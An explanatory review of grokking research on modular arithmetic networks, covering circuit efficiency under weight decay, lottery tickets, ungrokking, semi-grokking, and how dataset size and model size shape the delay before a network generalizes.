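The delay nearly disappeared, with test accuracy rising at about the same time as training accuracy had risen in the original network. Masks made before about 25,000 passes through the data, when the original network had not yet fully generalized, didn't lead to full generalization. The relative delay was shortest when 70% of the weights were removed, and the network didn't generalize when 90% were removed. Grokked tickets also shortened the delay in transformers and on sparse parity and MNIST.

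A grokked ticket starts with fewer weights than the full network and therefore a smaller norm, and either could have caused the faster generalization. To test the norm, Minegishi and colleagues scaled down the full network's starting weights until their norm matched the ticket's. They did this once for the Euclidean norm and once for the sum of the weights' absolute values. Both versions generalized much later than the ticket. To test sparsity, they removed the same proportion of weights at random or by one of three standard methods that choose weights before training. None of these networks generalized faster than the full one.

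The controls show that neither a small starting norm nor a small number of weights is enough to explain the result. The remaining explanation is the particular choice of weights, which contains information about the solution. The masks had periodic patterns, and the ticket's neurons became periodic by about 2,000 passes, when the original network's neurons still looked random. But the controls matched the norm only at the start of training, and all the networks ended with similar norms by the usual measure, so the experiment doesn't rule out a role for the norm during training.

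Minegishi and colleagues also found that a ticket with 81% of its weights removed could generalize without weight decay. They conclude that weight decay serves to find a good structure and is unnecessary afterwards. But the original network had trained with weight decay, so the mask already reflected its effects.

Their last experiment comes closest to extracting a circuit after training. They froze the weights of a network that had memorized its training pairs, then used a search procedure on the training data to choose which weights to switch off. After 2,000 passes, test accuracy averaged 92%. Ordinary training with weight decay from the same starting point reached 100%.

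Choosing which of many weights to keep is a powerful form of learning, so the search may have created some or all of the generalizing circuit rather than found it in the memorizing network. In 2020, the inventors of the search procedure showed that it can also find accurate subnetworks in networks whose weights are entirely random. Without a comparison to a random network of the same size, we can't tell from the 92% result how much of the circuit was there before the search.

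## Why would weight decay favor the generalizing circuit?

Once a network has memorized its training pairs, its training loss is low, and the test pairs play no part in training, so something else in the training process must favor the generalizing circuit. Varma and colleagues argue that it is weight decay, because the generalizing circuit produces larger logits than the memorizing circuit does with weights of the same overall size.

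Cross-entropy loss falls as the logits grow, while weight decay penalizes the weights that produce them. Suppose the generalizing circuit can produce a given set of logits with half the parameter norm the memorizing circuit needs. Because the penalty is proportional to the squared norm, it is a quarter as large for the generalizing circuit. A network that relies on stored answers can then lower its total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one. This leaves its answers on the training pairs unchanged and, as a side effect, improves its answers on unseen pairs.

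Varma and colleagues list three ingredients that together are enough to produce grokking:

- **A generalizing circuit.** The network can fit the training pairs with a memorizing circuit or a generalizing one, and only the generalizing one works on unseen pairs.
- **Efficiency.** The generalizing circuit reaches the same training loss with a smaller parameter norm.
- **Slow learning.** The generalizing circuit takes longer to develop, so the memorizing circuit dominates early in training.

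Nanda and colleagues had already provided evidence that a generalizing circuit exists and develops slowly, so only the claim about efficiency was new. In a similar list, also from 2023, Davies and colleagues had said only that training has some built-in preference for the generalizing circuit. Defining that preference in terms of efficiency lets researchers measure it.

### A model with two lookup tables

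To check that the ingredients are sufficient, Varma and colleagues used their model of two fixed tables, one of them right on every pair and the other only on training pairs. Each table gives a logit of 1 to one answer per input and 0 to all the others. Training can only change how strongly each table counts:

$$\text{logits} = w_G \times (\text{generalizing table}) + w_M \times (\text{memorizing table}).$$

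The correct answer to a training pair has logit $w_G + w_M$, so the cross-entropy loss depends only on this sum. Only weight decay can therefore favor one circuit over the other.

The model therefore needs a parameter norm for each table. Let $P_G$ and $P_M$ be the norms of the two circuits when their weights are 1. The circuit with the smaller P is more efficient. At other strengths, the norm is

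$$w^{1/\kappa}\,P.$$

The exponent comes from how the output of a simple network scales with its weights. In a network with κ layers, ReLU neurons and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^\kappa$, so multiplying every weight by $w^{1/\kappa}$ multiplies the output by $w$.

Now fix the total logit $w_G + w_M$ and look for the split with the smallest penalty,

$$P_G^2\,w_G^{2/\kappa} + P_M^2\,w_M^{2/\kappa}.$$

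Adding a little more logit to either circuit raises the penalty at a rate proportional to $P^2 w^{2/\kappa - 1}$. If κ is less than 2, this rate rises with w, so each further unit of logit costs more than the one before. The best split is where the two rates are equal, because otherwise moving some logit to the cheaper circuit would lower the penalty. Setting them equal gives

$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{P_M}{P_G}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

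The general theorem in the paper's appendix covers any number of circuits, as well as penalties based on other powers q of the norm. It gives each circuit a weight proportional to $P^{-q\kappa/(q-\kappa)}$. For ordinary weight decay, q = 2, which gives the ratio above.

If κ = 1 and the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of the generalizing circuit ($P_M = 2P_G$), the generalizing circuit contributes 2² = 4 times as much to the logit as the memorizing circuit, or four fifths of the total. With the same norms and κ = 1.5, it contributes 64 times as much.

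If κ is 2 or more, the rate no longer rises with w, and the best solution uses only the more efficient circuit. The table shows the penalty for a total logit of 10, with $P_G = 1$ and $P_M = 2$:

| $w_G$ | $w_M$ | Penalty at κ = 1 | Penalty at κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 125 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 400 | 18.6 |

Vikrant Varma discussed this threshold in an interview with Daniel Filan, and Filan compared it to investing. An investor does better to spread money across several options when returns are diminishing, and to put it all into the best option when returns are increasing.

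The theorem identifies the split with the lowest loss but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. At κ = 3, moving 0.1 of the logit from a purely memorizing network to the generalizing circuit raises the penalty from 18.57 to 18.66. Gradient descent makes small changes that lower the loss, so it could get stuck at the memorizing network even though the purely generalizing network has a quarter of the penalty.

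### Removing the ingredients

The model must also make the generalizing table slower to learn than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues write each weight as a product of two trained numbers, such as $w_G = w_{G1}w_{G2}$. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other one, so a product that starts with small numbers grows slowly. In their main simulation, $w_{G1}$ and $w_{M1}$ start at 0, $w_{M2}$ at 1 and $w_{G2}$ at 0.005. At first, each weight grows in proportion to the square of its second number, so the memorizing table gains strength 40,000 times as fast.

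They ran the simulation with 113 possible answers and κ = 1.2, changing one ingredient at a time:

| | $P_G$ | $P_M$ | $w_{G2}$ at the start | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ingredients | 1 | 2 | 0.005 | Falls long after training loss |
| Generalizing table less efficient | 4 | 2 | 0.005 | Stays high |
| Both tables equally fast | 1 | 2 | 1 | Falls along with training loss |

With all three ingredients, the generalizing table does not grow noticeably until around step 2,500. It then takes over from the memorizing table, and the total norm falls.

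The generalizing table can keep growing after the network memorizes the training pairs because weight decay stops the memorizing table from growing before the cross-entropy loss reaches zero. The remaining loss still pushes both tables equally toward larger logits. The weight penalty cancels this push on the memorizing table, but the penalty on the generalizing table is smaller, so that table keeps growing, although slowly while its two numbers are small.

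In the run with the less efficient generalizing table, that table reportedly never grows. By the formula, however, the best split would still give it an eighth of the memorizing table's weight. That would not change any answers, because the model gets an unseen pair right only if $w_G$ is larger than $w_M$.

No simulation removed the generalizing table entirely. That test was largely unnecessary because nothing else in the model can answer an unseen pair correctly.

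These results show that the ingredients are enough to produce the familiar curves, but they can't show that real networks contain those ingredients. Varma and colleagues say the model is meant to validate the ingredients, and they don't use it to predict how real training runs will go.

### Why stored answers should cost more

The model assumes that the rule is more efficient. The argument for this assumption compares a network trained on a set of examples with one trained on the same set plus one more. On average, the network with the extra example can't be more efficient. If it were, it would also have been the better solution for the smaller set, because it would have similar cross-entropy loss and a smaller weight penalty.

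The network needs additional weight norm to fit the extra example only if the original network gets it wrong. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer to every new pair in the addition table, but a memorizing circuit gets nearly all of them wrong, so its norm has to keep increasing as the training set grows.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) proves that a two-layer network with complex-valued weights can implement the rule for addition modulo M with 2M − 2 hidden neurons, while a lookup table with one neuron per input pair needs M². For M = 113, that is 224 neurons compared with 12,769.

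The gap in norm is probably much smaller than the gap in neurons, because a real network doesn't need a separate neuron for each stored pair. It can store many answers through small changes to weights that it also uses for other pairs. The norm needed for memorization should rise as the training set grows, but the argument doesn't establish how fast. Varma and colleagues expect a lookup table to need less norm than the rule for a handful of examples, which implies a crossover at some critical dataset size. They also point out that if the full table is small enough, the rule may never need less norm than the table.

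### Measuring efficiency

Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers of the same size as Nanda's, trained on addition modulo 113. They couldn't separate the norms of two circuits within one network, so they trained networks that should each contain only one circuit.

"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" obtained purely memorizing networks by replacing all the training labels with random ones. Because this left no rule to learn, the paper assumed that the entire parameter norm at the end of training served memorization.

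To get purely generalizing networks, the team trained networks on large parts of the correct table and checked their logits. Each network produces 113 logits for each of 12,769 pairs, or about 1.44 million numbers. The trigonometric algorithm can produce only combinations of 56 patterns in these numbers, one wave in a + b − c for each frequency. The team kept a network only if these patterns accounted for more than 95% of the norm of its logits.

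They varied the dataset size, the strength of weight decay and the random seed (which sets the starting weights). For each run, they recorded the parameter norm and the logit of the correct label. They then sorted the runs into six groups with similar logits and compared the norms within each group.

As predicted, the norm needed to reach a given logit increased with the number of training examples for memorizing networks but stayed the same for generalizing networks. However, the measurements of generalizing networks cover only dataset sizes large enough to produce such networks, so they don't directly test the small sizes where memorization should need the smaller norm.

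The norms also varied widely between seeds, especially for memorizing networks. The most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Generalizing circuits' efficiency advantage is therefore a tendency that may not hold for every pair of circuits.

Generalizing networks varied so much that, in the pooled data, those with larger norms didn't appear to have larger logits. The link between norm and logits became clear only among runs with the same seed and dataset size but different weight decay. A seed that leads to an inefficient circuit gives a large norm with modest logits, so pooling seeds obscures the trend within each seed.

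### Why do seeds differ?

Varma and colleagues suggest that many circuits implement the same algorithm with different efficiency, and that the starting weights determine which one the network learns. For modular addition, the networks might differ in their key frequencies. Filan doubted that one set of frequencies would be much better than another. Varma replied that networks also differ in how many frequencies they use and in the relative strength of each.

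The choice of frequencies can matter even when their number and strengths stay the same. For example, with p = 11 and two frequencies of strength 1, the right answer always scores 2. With frequencies 1 and 2, the closest wrong answer scores 1.26, for a margin of 0.74. With frequencies 1 and 3, it scores 0.70, for a margin of 1.30. This example can't account for the variation that Varma and colleagues measured, because they compared networks by the correct answer's logit, which is 2 in both cases. But cross-entropy loss depends on the margin, so the correct answer's logit is an incomplete measure of how useful a circuit is.

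*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks trained with different learning rules (the procedures for updating the weights). The same periodic computation appeared in circuits that ranged from concentrated to spread over nearly the whole network. The circuit's effective size depended on the learning rule but varied little between seeds. Size isn't the same as efficiency, but this consistency makes it less likely that circuit size explains the variation between seeds. The dependence on the learning rule also means that efficiency measurements made with one rule may not hold for others.

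Varma doesn't assume that gradient descent finds the most efficient circuit from every starting point. He told Filan that practitioners often train many copies of a network with different seeds and keep the best few, which would be pointless if they all reached the same optimum.

### Circuits that share their weights

In the two-table model, each circuit has its own norm, and the circuits interact only when their logits are added. Varma called this "completely unrealistic" in the interview. In real networks, he said, much of the norm comes from the same weights before and after grokking, and the overlap is far greater than expected by chance. He thinks this is probably because both circuits use weights that happened to be large at the start.

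The norms of two separately trained networks don't determine the weight decay penalty for a network that contains both circuits, because the circuits can share weights. Suppose each circuit needs a contribution of magnitude 1 from one weight. If they use separate weights, the sum of squares is 1 + 1 = 2. If they use the same weight, the contributions add, so the square is 4 when their signs match and 0 when their signs are opposite.

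Real circuits also change while training scales them up or down. Varma expects a memorizing circuit to change into other memorizing circuits as it shrinks. He also points out that weight decay can penalize copying a circuit less than scaling it up, if the network has room for a copy. In the two-table model, this happens when κ is less than 2.

Random labels may also inflate estimates of the weight norm needed for memorization, because they remove the symmetry of addition. A network that learns the true sums can store 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 as one entry. For a random 30% of the table for modulus 113, this would reduce the entries from about 3,830 to about 3,260, or by 15%. The reduction would be larger with more of the table in the training set, and nearly half for the full table. The norm would still rise with the number of examples, but more slowly than with random labels.

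The team tracked both circuits in one randomly chosen training run. They measured the generalizing circuit by the trigonometric part of the correct answer's logit and the memorizing circuit by the rest. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm peaked. The generalizing circuit's part of the logit was larger than the memorizing circuit's by about step 1,500, test loss began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000.

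The order of events fits the theory, but between steps 200 and 1,500 both circuits' logits rose while the total norm fell. Moving norm from one fixed circuit to the other can't produce that. Varma and colleagues suggest that training was making the network more efficient, possibly by removing weights that neither circuit needed. They also warn that their measure tends to overestimate the generalizing circuit and underestimate the memorizing one, because both circuits raise the same logits on training pairs.

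The explanation also assumes that there are no important circuits between lookup tables and the full rule. Varma and colleagues say this absence is why test performance changes sharply in tasks like modular arithmetic. But they mention a kind of memorization that gives the same answer to 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, which captures part of the rule. If many intermediate circuits exist, weight decay could move a network through a series of partial improvements, and describing it would require more than two circuits.

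The separate measurements are good evidence that memorization requires larger weights as the dataset grows and that implementing the rule doesn't. They are weaker evidence that this difference causes the generalizing circuit to replace the memorizing one during an ordinary training run.

### Why is the rule slow to learn?

The efficiency argument explains why training should end with the generalizing circuit, but not why a network would learn the less efficient circuit first. In the two-table model, the generalizing table is slow only because the researchers gave it a small starting value, and they list the real cause as an open question.

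Their best guess, taken from a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, is that the rule needs several parts that are useful only in combination. If a circuit's output is the product of two small numbers, increasing either one has little effect until the other has grown too. Growth is slow at first, speeds up as the parts begin to reinforce each other, and levels off when weight decay balances it. A network can memorize its examples separately, so each stored answer lowers the loss immediately. Varma also suggests that a random network already contains most of what memorization needs, and that training only has to supply the answers.

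The equations that Wang and colleagues derived for waves have this form, with three strengths that multiply each other. If all three equal S and weight decay is negligible, S grows at a rate proportional to S². The time until growth becomes rapid is then inversely proportional to the initial value of S, so a wave that starts half as strong takes twice as long.

This account works only if the starting weights contain some trace of the rule, because a product of zeros has no gradient. Varma considers the most plausible explanation to be a lottery ticket one, in which the random weights contain very weak versions of the final circuit. The account also doesn't imply that networks always learn rules slowly. In experiments by Du and colleagues, small transformers learned to add before they memorized the wrong sums in their training data.

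### Waiting for a useful gradient

Tian places the cause of the delay in the way a two-layer network passes error signals backward. The hidden layer turns each input pair into a list of activations F, and the output layer multiplies them by its weights V to produce the scores FV. With squared-error loss, and leaving aside some centering of the data, the training signal that reaches the hidden layer is

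$$(Y - FV)\,V^\top,$$

where Y contains the correct answers. This is the remaining error multiplied by the output weights.

At the start of training, the output weights are random, so the signal to the hidden layer is mostly noise and that layer hardly changes. In a wide network, the output layer can still quickly fit the training pairs by combining the hidden layer's random activations, and this fit looks like memorization. Once the fit is perfect, the error is zero, so the hidden layer stops receiving a signal before it has learned anything useful.

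Weight decay prevents a perfect fit. Tian proves that, under simplifying assumptions about the inputs and a wide hidden layer, the signal that remains is proportional to the strength of weight decay and points toward features related to the correct answers. Each hidden neuron then improves independently, by increasing how strongly its output varies with the correct answer:

$$E(\mathbf{w}) = \tfrac12\,\lVert \tilde Y^\top \sigma(X\mathbf{w}) \rVert^2.$$

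Here **w** is the neuron's list of input weights, X contains the input pairs, σ is the activation function and $\tilde Y$ contains the correct answers with their average subtracted. When a network with squaring neurons trains on the full table for addition with an odd modulus, the weights at every local maximum of E form a wave with a single frequency. The slow stage therefore ends in the same waves that researchers find in grokked networks.

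Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons on 40% of the addition table modulo 71. On average over 15 seeds, the output weights changed before the hidden weights. The networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. Tian doesn't consider weight decay necessary in general, because other changes to training can also preserve the signal.

A better test of the explanation is to set the output weights to zero at the start of training. If random output weights hide the useful signal, the hidden layer should then learn sooner. It did for moduli of 41, 89 and 127. In deeper networks, learning sometimes took 100 passes through the data instead of 1,000.

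The proofs don't say how long the stages last. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, estimate this for networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by $c^D$. They break the correct answers down into patterns and ask how easily small weight changes can adjust the network's output along each one. Call this ease Λ. If Λ stays fixed while the network fits its training data, the share of the pattern left as error is

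$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda + D\lambda},$$

where λ is the strength of weight decay, scaled to match the loss. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 1 keeps 2% of its error, while one with Λ = 0.02 keeps half. The largest relative errors are thus in the patterns that the network represents worst.

Those errors then drive further learning. For modular addition, Pracher and colleagues follow one wave and find that the remaining error can increase its Λ, which makes the wave easier to express and reduces the error. Weight decay both leaves the error that drives this growth and shrinks the weights that carry it. When weight decay is weak, the wait is proportional to

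$$\frac{1}{\text{learning rate} \times \text{weight decay}},$$

so halving the weight decay doubles the delay.

The team checked this on a grid of 7,560 settings of learning rate and weight decay for two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 23. Among the networks that grokked, the time until test accuracy first reached 10% followed the predicted relationship. The same relationship held for the time to 80% accuracy in a grid of 1,890 transformer settings, although the theory doesn't strictly apply to transformers.

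The match in timing is not enough to confirm the mechanism. Pracher and colleagues cite two 2026 papers that derive the same relationship for linear models, whose features never change. Their own theory also assumes that correcting the error strengthens the wave, and it models one wave at a time. More direct evidence comes from a network trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Its periodic structure kept developing between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy reached its maximum early in that period.

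In both theories, weight decay helps determine how fast the rule develops, whereas the slow start in the two-table model does not depend on it. Both theories also rely on squared-error loss, which a network can reduce to zero by fitting its training data exactly. Varma and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero, so some error signal remains even without weight decay. The theories therefore do not directly explain the delay in the transformers whose efficiency the researchers measured.

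## How do dataset size and model size decide which circuit wins?

The norm needed for memorization rises with the number of training examples, while the norm needed for the rule stays the same. If, as Varma and colleagues expect, a few examples are cheaper to store than the rule is to compute, the memorizing circuit starts out more efficient and loses its lead where the two norms cross. That crossing is the critical dataset size:

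$$P_M(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_G,$$

where $P_M(D)$ is the norm needed to memorize D examples and $P_G$ is the norm needed for the rule, both at the same logit.

### How sharp is the crossing?

In the two-table model, the best split between the circuits depends on the ratio of these norms. The measurements don't supply a formula for $P_M(D)$, so take the simplest case, in which each stored example adds the same amount to the squared norm. For κ below 2, the split from the previous section then becomes

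$$\frac{w_G}{w_M} = \left(\frac{D}{D_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{\kappa/(2-\kappa)}.$$

| Training set size | $w_G/w_M$ at κ = 1 | at κ = 1.5 | at κ = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of $D_{\text{crit}}$ | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.000002 |
| 80% of $D_{\text{crit}}$ | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| $D_{\text{crit}}$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 125% of $D_{\text{crit}}$ | 1.25 | 1.95 | 69 |
| Twice $D_{\text{crit}}$ | 2 | 8 | 520,000 |

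In this model, a network answers unseen pairs correctly when the ratio is above 1. The ratio crosses 1 at the same size in every column, but the balance shifts gradually at κ = 1 and almost all at once at κ = 1.9.

The strength of weight decay, α, doesn't appear in the formula because it multiplies the whole penalty. For a given total logit, changing α scales the penalty of every split by the same factor, so the same split still has the lowest penalty. Stronger decay lowers the total logit and may change how long the network takes to generalize, but it shouldn't change the critical size.

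This argument requires some weight decay, because at α = 0 every split has zero penalty. Both circuits must also fit the training examples equally well, and their norms must grow with the logit in the same way. Otherwise the crossing could depend on the total logit, which varies with α.

### Ungrokking

If the critical size is real, a network should be able to lose a rule it has already learned. When a network that has grokked on a large dataset continues training on a subset below the critical size, the memorizing circuit becomes more efficient, so weight decay should shift the network back toward it. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect before looking for it and named it ungrokking.

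Neural networks can lose old abilities when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is a more specific prediction, because the network continues training on its original data with some examples removed and none added. Test accuracy should stay high as many examples are removed, then collapse around a particular dataset size, and that size should be the same at every strength of weight decay.

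The team trained one-layer transformers on the full addition table modulo 113, continued training them on subsets of different sizes, and measured test accuracy once training had settled. Accuracy stayed high on the larger subsets and fell sharply to near zero on the small ones. Accuracy at each subset size was nearly the same for different weight decays.

A finer set of runs used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 examples, each about 25% larger than the one before, with ten seeds per size. Training accuracy stayed at 100% in every run. Test accuracy settled near 70% at around 800 to 1,000 examples, or 6 to 8% of the table, so the drop is gradual at this finer spacing. Over the same range of sizes, the ratio between the two circuits' logits on the correct answer changed by six orders of magnitude, although the method for separating those logits is only approximate.

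The test was repeated on nine other tasks from modular arithmetic and permutations, with 100,000 further training steps. Test accuracy fell in many cases, often to nearly zero. For most tasks, the drop came at the same dataset size regardless of weight decay.

The dependence on size makes this good evidence, because networks that simply forgot the pairs they no longer saw would also have forgotten them on the larger subsets, and these networks did not. Ungrokking also differs from the collapse in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), where a network trained without weight decay loses test accuracy on its original dataset after about ten million steps. Circuit efficiency does not predict that collapse.

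### Semi-grokking

The theory is less definite about training a new network at the critical size. If κ is 2 or more, the network ends up with only one circuit, and each run either groks or doesn't. If κ is below 2, the network should end up with a mixture of both circuits, and its test accuracy should rise late to a middling level. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking, and they looked for it without knowing which case applied.

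It is hard to observe because the time to generalize grows faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and the critical size is well below the smallest datasets on which anyone had demonstrated grokking. The efficiency of both circuits also varies with the seed, so each run has its own critical size. The team therefore trained many networks on datasets slightly larger than their best estimate of the critical size, in the hope that a few would have circuits of about equal efficiency. They used ten seeds at each of 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples, which is 12 to 16% of the table.

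Of these 200 runs, at least six showed clear semi-grokking when training ended. One settled at 83% test accuracy after several brief spikes. Memorization with symmetry can't explain that accuracy, since swapping the two numbers would give the network the answers to only 12 to 16% of the unseen pairs.

Many other runs paused at intermediate accuracy and then went on to generalize fully. The team chose one run to describe in detail because it was striking. With 1,532 training examples, its test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100%. By comparison, the main network of Nanda and colleagues, trained on 30% of the table, finished the whole process by about step 14,000.

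Varma and colleagues suspect that training finds a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient than the last and slower to learn. At each plateau, the current one would be evenly matched with the memorizing circuit until a more efficient one develops. The sudden drop in norm fits this, but nobody has compared the circuits before and after such a jump. They also guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would become ordinary grokking with longer training. If so, some of the six clear cases are plateaus that would have ended had the experiment run longer, and a stable mixture of circuits may be rarer than the count suggests.

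### One critical size or several?

The two experiments gave different critical dataset sizes. Networks ended at about 70% accuracy after ungrokking on 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from random weights reached 70% with about 2,000. Starting from a network that already generalizes cuts the data needed by more than half.

In every ungrokking run, the final training loss was lower than in a run from random weights. The networks that started from random weights therefore had not found the best available solution, either because they were stuck or because they needed more training. A network that has trained on the full table already contains a good generalizing circuit and only has to keep it.

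Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training determine which circuits are available to compare. It is safer to treat it as a range for a given task and network. *To grok or not to grok* and the early experiments at OpenAI also suggest that the range depends on weight decay, although under the theory it should not. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) claims that grokking can occur below the critical size.

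### Does stronger weight decay reduce the data needed?

*To grok or not to grok* found that when some training labels were wrong, networks with stronger weight decay generalized from smaller parts of the table. Power and colleagues had found in 2022, using only correct labels, that weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize. If the critical size doesn't depend on weight decay, something else must explain both results.

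Limited training time is one possible explanation, because a network can be above its critical size and still fail to generalize before training stops. The wait for generalization grows as the dataset shrinks. It is also inversely proportional to weight decay, a relationship that *Omnigrok* (2022) had derived before Pracher and colleagues. In the permutation task, removing each further 1% of the table lengthened the wait by 40 to 50%. If the inverse relationship held there too, ten times the weight decay would offset removing about six more percentage points of the table. The smallest successful dataset could then shrink without any change in the critical size.

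This probably explains much of what Power and colleagues saw, because they normally stopped training after 100,000 steps. It may also explain why grokking fails in Manir and Rupa's experiments when weight decay is too weak. Grokking also fails there when weight decay is too strong, but that may be because the network can't keep its weights large enough to work.

Ungrokking experiments start with a network that already has the generalizing circuit, so they largely avoid the problem of whether training lasted long enough for the circuit to form. The overlapping ungrokking curves are therefore better evidence about the critical dataset size than any experiment that starts from random weights.

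Wrong labels are the other candidate, and they break one of the theory's conditions. The rule can't fit a wrong label, so the two circuits no longer do equally well on the training set. A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose again that each stored label adds an amount c to the squared norm, so that the rule costs $cD_{\text{crit}}$, and let ξ be the share of wrong labels. The network has three options:

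| What the network does | Squared norm | Remaining training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stores every label | $cD$ | about 0 |
| Computes the rule and stores the exceptions | $c(D_{\text{crit}} + \xi D)$ | about 0 |
| Computes the rule only | $cD_{\text{crit}}$ | L |

Memorizing every example is less efficient than learning the rule and memorizing only the exceptions once the dataset size $D$ exceeds $D_{\text{crit}}/(1-\xi)$, where $D_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical size for clean labels and $\xi$ is the fraction of wrong labels. This threshold does not depend on the strength of weight decay. With 35% wrong labels, it is 1.54 times $D_{\text{crit}}$.

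But the network can also give up on the wrong labels. That leaves a loss of L, which doesn't depend on the norm, so the strength of weight decay now matters. The rule alone beats storing everything when

$$D > D_{\text{crit}} + \frac{2L}{\alpha c}.$$

This threshold falls as weight decay gets stronger. When α is large enough, the threshold drops below 1.54 $D_{\text{crit}}$, but it can never drop below $D_{\text{crit}}$. So weight decay can reduce the data needed to generalize when labels are wrong, even if the theory is correct for clean labels.

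The calculation ignores sharing between circuits, and *To grok or not to grok* differs from Varma's experiments in other ways, such as using quadratic activations and a squared-error loss. Its comparisons also include networks without weight decay, which the theory doesn't cover. Wrong labels can't explain the result of Power and colleagues, whose data had none, so training time must matter at least there. An experiment with clean labels and very long runs could separate the two explanations. The advantage of strong weight decay should fade as training continues if time is the cause, but be absent from the start if wrong labels are the cause.

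### Wider networks need less data

The experiments so far kept network size fixed. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, varied both network size and the amount of data. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and changed the width, which is the number of values used to represent each symbol. Networks with a width of 64 needed 3,000 training examples to reach nearly perfect test accuracy, while those with a width of 32 needed 4,000. Each result is an average over 11 seeds.

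They also measured how much a network can memorize by giving it random labels for all 12,769 pairs, with the same label for a + b and b + a. Wider networks stored more. A narrow network therefore needs more data to generalize and has room to memorize less of it, and the combination produces four kinds of training:

| Training | When it occurs | Example | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More data than the network can store | Width 8, 3,000 examples | Stores part of the data, then begins to generalize while training accuracy is still rising |
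| Memorization only | Data fits, but is below the critical size | Width 32, 2,600 examples | Fits the training set and never generalizes |
| Semi-grokking | Data is close to the critical size | Width 32, 3,000 examples | Generalizes late and only partly |
| Grokking | Data fits and is above the critical size | Width 64, 3,000 examples | Fits the training set, then generalizes fully |

Huang and colleagues call the memorization-only case "ungrokking", although those networks start from random weights and have no rule to lose.

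Unlike grokking, progression doesn't need weight decay to favor generalization over memorization. A network that can't store all its training examples still has a high training loss, and it can reduce that loss further only by learning the rule. Consistent with this, the parameter norm rises when a network generalizes by progression and falls when it groks. Progression is unreliable, since only some of the seeds at width 8 showed it clearly.

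These experiments show a clear trend with width but don't establish its cause. Huang and colleagues identify the critical size from final test accuracy and don't measure the efficiency of either circuit, so a narrow network that learns the rule slowly would look the same as one with a larger critical size. The runs by Varma and colleagues, which lasted up to millions of epochs, show how much training time can matter near the threshold. The efficiency theory doesn't predict the direction of the trend, because width could change the norm that each circuit needs.

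Huang and colleagues then made each network learn a second task that it could only memorize. They mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random labels. Addition now generalized only in networks about 1,570 times larger than those that had generalized when trained on addition alone. They suggest that memorizing the random labels uses up the network's capacity and prevents it from switching to the rule for addition. When they gave the two tasks separate weights, addition generalized in a smaller network, which supports the idea that the tasks interfere. But doubling the number of random labels hardly changed the size required. If a shortage of capacity were the whole explanation, more labels should have required a noticeably larger network.

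### A race between two learning speeds

Dataset size and model size also affect whether a network memorizes its training set before it learns the rule. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied this for division modulo a prime, training networks on half of the division table. At modulus 113, that is 6,328 examples, far more than the critical sizes discussed above, so the networks that were large enough learned the rule.

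Song and Ye found that a network large enough to memorize its training data does not always grok. They estimated that their two-layer transformers can store about 0.785 bits per weight. The training labels at modulus 113 contain about 43,000 bits if treated as random, so roughly 55,000 weights should be enough to store them. Networks with well above the required capacity could have memorized the data, but they learned the rule first and generalized without any delay.

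The researchers then compared two learning times. The memorization time is the number of epochs a network needs to fit a random-label dataset with the same information content. The generalization time is the number it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems. Both times get shorter as networks grow, but at first the memorization time falls faster. Small networks therefore learn the rule before they memorize, while networks beyond a certain size memorize first.

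Memorization time depends mainly on the share f of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\,e^{11.1 f} \text{ epochs}.$$

A model takes about 1,030 epochs to memorize data that would fill 40% of its capacity, and about 37 epochs to memorize data that would fill 10%. The time it takes to generalize falls more steadily, by a little over half each time the number of weights doubles.

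The size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across ten primes from 97 to 139. However, the crossing size was about 48% larger. The two sizes are also not fully independent, because the generalization time and the delay both come from the same accuracy curves.

The fitted laws also predict a second crossing, because memorization takes at least a few epochs however large the network is, while the predicted generalization time keeps falling as the network grows. At a prime modulus of 113, the laws imply that grokking occurs only in networks with between roughly 240,000 and 5 million weights, with no delay in smaller or larger ones. This range narrows as the modulus grows, since a larger table takes longer to memorize and supplies more examples of the rule, and it should disappear at a modulus of about 168.

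Song and Ye tested this on larger primes. The window did narrow, but they still found five network sizes that grokked consistently at primes of 173, 181 and 191. They found none at 193, 197 and 199. This agrees with the observation in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that grokking is generally less extreme on larger datasets.

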